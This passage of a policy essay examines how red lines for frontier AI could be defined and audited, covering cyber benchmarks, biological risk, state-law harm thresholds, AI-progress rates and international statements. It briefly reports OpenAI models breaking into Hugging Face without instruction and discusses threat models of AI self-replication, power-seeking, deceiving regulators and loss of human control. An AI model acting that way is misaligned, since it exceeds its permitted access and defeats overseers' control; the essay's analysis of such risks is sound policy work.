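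In principle, people with any view of AI risk could accept this approach, since each can put their own numbers into the same formula. That would show where they disagree without resolving the disagreement, and a company that wanted to release a model could choose the lower numbers. Experts in the survey thought companies were likely to play down risks to stay under a threshold (1.44). Their average was zero on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a release.

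An auditor would also need an accepted way to calculate the risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on what counts as the state of the art in risk modeling, although the EU's code of practice requires companies to use it. Nobody can list most of the ways a general-purpose AI system might fail, the way engineers can for a nuclear reactor.

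Companies have not set clear limits to check against either. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' published policies against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition.

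### A cyber line without the dollars

Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber line that does not depend on the dollar estimate. The lowest version applies once a model can complete The Last Ones at all, using no more than 100 million tokens, with the software and the number of runs fixed in advance. Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten runs, GPT-5.5 completed two and Mythos Preview completed six.

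The rule would have treated OpenAI and Anthropic alike in April 2026. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High under its own policy and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the test, but Anthropic's policy had no formal cyber threshold. Anthropic restricted the model anyway, but outsiders could not have predicted this from its policy.

Anterola and colleagues did not want a single lucky run to decide the result, so their rule applies only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. But with the standard method they chose, one success is always enough to meet this condition, so more runs make a model more likely to cross the line. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of crossing it in ten runs and a 92 percent chance in fifty. The rule would be more consistent if it required a minimum success rate and enough runs to measure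 it.

With that change, this is probably the easiest of the proposed lines to audit. An outside body can run the same test on every company's models and publish the count. Skeptics may still object, perhaps rightly, that a simulated network is easier than a real one, but they can examine the simulation and suggest a harder one.

### Why biology has no figure

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and could not find a defensible number. They divide an attack into six stages: planning, getting the materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, releasing it and avoiding detection. An attacker has to complete every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If AI raises the chance of completing planning from 40 to 80 percent, but a later stage still succeeds only 1 percent of the time, the whole attack cannot succeed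 more than 1 percent of the time.

This is somewhat reassuring, because current models help most with information, while several later stages depend on materials and practical skill. But an attacker may have more than one way to complete a stage. If two independent routes each work 10 percent of the time, the chance that at least one works is 19 percent, so an analyst who considers only one would underestimate that chance by almost half. Laboratory automation and AI tools for designing proteins may also weaken the practical barriers.

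The larger problem is that nobody can check the estimates against real events. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no useful record of how often people try, how often they succeed or how much harm follows. Cyber researchers, by contrast, have breach reports and databases of software flaws. Better interviews with experts can improve the estimates for biological attacks but can't show whether they are right.

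There is also no biological equivalent of The Last Ones. Anterola and colleagues found no test that was hard enough for the best models, accepted by outside researchers, and broad enough to cover the whole chain.

They do describe what a line could look like if the evidence existed. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine their estimates, including their uncertainty. The line might apply if, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results, the model at least doubled an attacker's chance of success, with the gains concentrated in the stages that now stop most attackers.

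That is effectively a precautionary trigger with a numerical threshold. It requires action if the simulation gives at least a 10 percent chance that the model doubles the danger. People who want stronger proof could argue for 50 percent, and those who want more caution for 2 percent. Bargaining over one visible number is better than arguing about whether a danger is "significant", but the number would mean little until the experts' estimates improved.

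### Harm as state laws define it

Legislators have found it easier to agree on the size of a catastrophe than on its probability. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

The California figures apply to a single incident, so they are not directly comparable to an annual total. In the network example, the $12 billion came from 3,000 successful attacks costing $4 million each, far below the law's $1 billion threshold. A model could therefore add $12 billion of damage a year without causing a catastrophe as the law defines it, unless about 250 of those attacks were part of the same incident.

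For biological weapons, California's legal definition of a catastrophe is much broader than the companies' thresholds. It would include an attack that killed 60 people, while the companies mostly wrote their thresholds for far deadlier attacks. A company could therefore comply with its own policy on mass-casualty weapons and still have to consider smaller attacks under the law.

People with very different forecasts can accept such a definition, because almost everyone agrees that 50 deaths would be a disaster. After an incident, investigators can count the dead and add up the damage, though they may struggle to show how much the model contributed. An auditor assessing a model before any incident still has to estimate probabilities. The definition is therefore useful for deciding which harms companies should plan for, but it is a poor trigger for stopping a model in time.

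### The rate of AI progress

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a limit on how fast models improve. Unlike OpenAI's perplexity proposal, which concerns how advanced a model is, this one concerns the speed at which a company's models advance. It has three steps:

1. Measure progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. They suggest the Epoch Capabilities Index, which stays useful as long as some of its tests are still difficult.
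2. Calculate the normal rate of progress over a fixed period in the past. If the period moved forward each year, a steady acceleration would keep raising the baseline and might never trigger the rule.
3. Compare a company's newest leading model with one it released at least three months earlier. The line applies if progress between them was at least five times the normal rate.

The factor of five comes from OpenAI's policy, whose highest threshold for AI research is a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress in one. Anterola and colleagues take "several months" to mean three, and show that both then produce the same amount of extra progress:

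Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months

OpenAI: (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months

But the two rules can apply to different companies. A company that doubled its rate of progress and stayed at that rate would gain an extra year of progress every year without ever crossing the fivefold line. Anyone who considers Anthropic's doubling dangerous should see the shared line as a minimum.

Real numbers show how much the choice matters. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its leading model scored 145 points in November 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 161 points 134 days later, a rate of about 44 points a year. Between two of its models from 2024 and early 2025, the rate was about 16 points a year. Anterola and colleagues count this 2.7-fold speedup as well below the line.

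METR's November 2026 investigation used the same index but a different baseline. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that, in METR's comparison, the past year brought as much progress as the period from October 2023 to October 2025.

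| Line or estimate | Baseline | Speed compared with the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's threshold, February 2026 | 2018 to 2024 | 2 times |
| Anthropic's threshold, July 2026 | Fastest sustained rate without much help from AI | 2 times |
| Shared line proposed by Anterola and colleagues | 2018 to 2024, or 2024 alone | 5 times, over at least three months |
| Their estimate for Mythos Preview | Early 2024 to early 2025 | 2.7 times |
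| METR's estimate for Anthropic | Before October 2025 | 1.9 times |

The last two estimates are compatible because METR's baseline includes most of 2025, when progress had already sped up. For example, if the rate before October 2025 was 1.3 times the 2024 rate, METR's estimate of 1.9 times its baseline would be about 2.5 times the 2024 rate. The estimates also cover different periods, and the one for Mythos Preview is based on only a few models.

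A rule has to name its baseline, or a company can choose a baseline that keeps it below the red line. The rule should also allow for measurement error. METR's interval includes a twofold increase, so it cannot show whether Anthropic had reached a doubling, but it rules out a fivefold increase.

The index does not show what caused the acceleration. METR needed internal data and interviews to conclude that AI, rather than faster growth in training compute, was responsible for most of it. Even then, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the work, according to ETV Bharat. Staff using the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports, while progress had only roughly doubled, so a threshold based on productivity would have led to a very different result.

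Anterola and colleagues argue that rapid progress could justify more safeguards whatever its cause. The argument is strong because a company has less time to prepare for every danger when its models improve faster. It also gives people who doubt that AI could escape human control a separate reason to accept the line. People who think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work have less reason to accept it.

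Outsiders can calculate the rate from public scores, but they may get it late. METR learned of three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. An auditor who had to wait for their release would have missed them. The rate also reflects past progress, since a model's score depends on research that people and older models did before that model existed.

### Broad political wording

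International statements have avoided most of these difficulties by leaving out the numbers. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings on extreme risks, agreed on five red lines in Beijing. Schuett and colleagues list them, and each leaves something open:

| Subject | What no AI system should do | What signatories could still dispute |
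| --- | --- | --- |
| Replication and improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | Whether approving a research program approves every improvement it produces |
| Power | Act to increase its power and influence unduly | Which increases are undue |
| Weapons | Substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the weapons conventions | How much help is substantial |
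| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out, by itself, attacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm | How large the losses must be |
| Deception | Be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines | How anyone would find out |

The wording also mixes abilities with behavior. A test could show that a model can carry out a cyberattack, but the line on power concerns what a model does, so a regulator would have to monitor the model in use.

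The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it would be to apply these lines. One signatory could fairly read the text to mean that OpenAI's models had crossed the cyber line, because they broke into another company without being instructed to. Another could just as fairly ask whether the losses were serious enough.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. Its authors considered mentioning human extinction but decided not to. One of them explained in an online discussion that the word would have kept most heads of state and organizations from signing. They wrote about losing "meaningful human control" instead, because that loss would come before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction, and policymakers found it more concrete.

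The wording puts the red line at loss of control, an earlier event than extinction. This disappointed some readers who worry about extinction, but the choice was sensible. People who fear extinction and people who fear that companies will hand important decisions to unreliable machines can both oppose losing control, and neither group has to accept the other's forecast.

The call does not specify what an auditor should measure. CeSIA, the French AI safety center that helped organize it, also coordinated the work on harmonized thresholds. CeSIA has therefore worked both on wording that governments might sign and on tests that could make such wording enforceable, and it has found the tests much harder.

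### The more concrete the line, the further from the danger

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organizations in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split on whether red lines were a good way to deal with it. People can therefore agree that a danger is serious and still disagree about drawing a red line.

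A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit described the main difficulty. The more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the abstract risk that people worry about. In this case, the risk is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better successors without human help. Three possible lines show the problem:

| Line | What an auditor would need | What the line could miss |
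| --- | --- | --- |
| AI must not improve itself without human approval | An agreed meaning of "improve itself" and "approval" | Rapid acceleration that people approve at every step |
| AI must not double the rate of AI progress | Internal scores, and evidence about what caused the change | A dangerous model that arrives at the normal pace |
| A benchmark index must not rise at five times its 2024 rate for three months | Scores and dates | A doubling that lasts for years, or new abilities that the index does not measure |

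Anthropic's position in late 2026 would differ under each of the three lines. It had probably not crossed the broad line, because people still directed its research and approved its models. Its own doubling threshold counts expected progress as well as progress already made. On that basis, Anthropic stated in its amended November prospectus that it had met the threshold, as Zinner reported, although METR's estimate could not confirm that progress had already doubled. The company was far from the fivefold line, which is the easiest of the three to check.

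The interviewees raised other objections. One researcher at an AI company expected verification to be "a nightmare". Another thought that AI might pass a fixed threshold without much happening, which would make the rule look silly and could block useful progress. A former company researcher pointed out that a line holds back good work if it is drawn too early and is useless if it is drawn too late. Another former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which is a fair defense of simple rules when the alternative is trusting a company to judge its own models.

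Almost all the interviewees supported measures to increase transparency, and five clearly preferred them to fixed thresholds. Field and colleagues most often heard proposals for mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research, and for more outside knowledge of the models that companies use internally. The sample was small and not random, so the numbers matter less than the interviewees' reasons. Experts in the survey also agreed that companies should tell an independent public body when a model crosses a red line (1.35), and they supported this slightly more than a pause.

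Reporting is the easiest requirement to agree on, partly because it doesn't force anyone to stop work. A rule that can also require a halt could put its purpose and its tests in separate documents. Governments would sign a short statement of what they want to prevent, such as losing human control over AI development. An independent panel would choose the tests that currently give the best warning, publish its reasons and replace each test when it became too easy. Crossing the threshold on any current test would trigger the agreed response. The rule would not treat a model as safe just because it stayed below all of them.

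Governments would then have to accept tests that did not exist when they signed. Skeptics might fear that the panel would keep tightening the tests, and worried people might fear that companies would persuade the panel to loosen them. Both fears would ease if every new test had to meet published criteria like Karnofsky's and the panel could not relax a test while a model was close to failing it.
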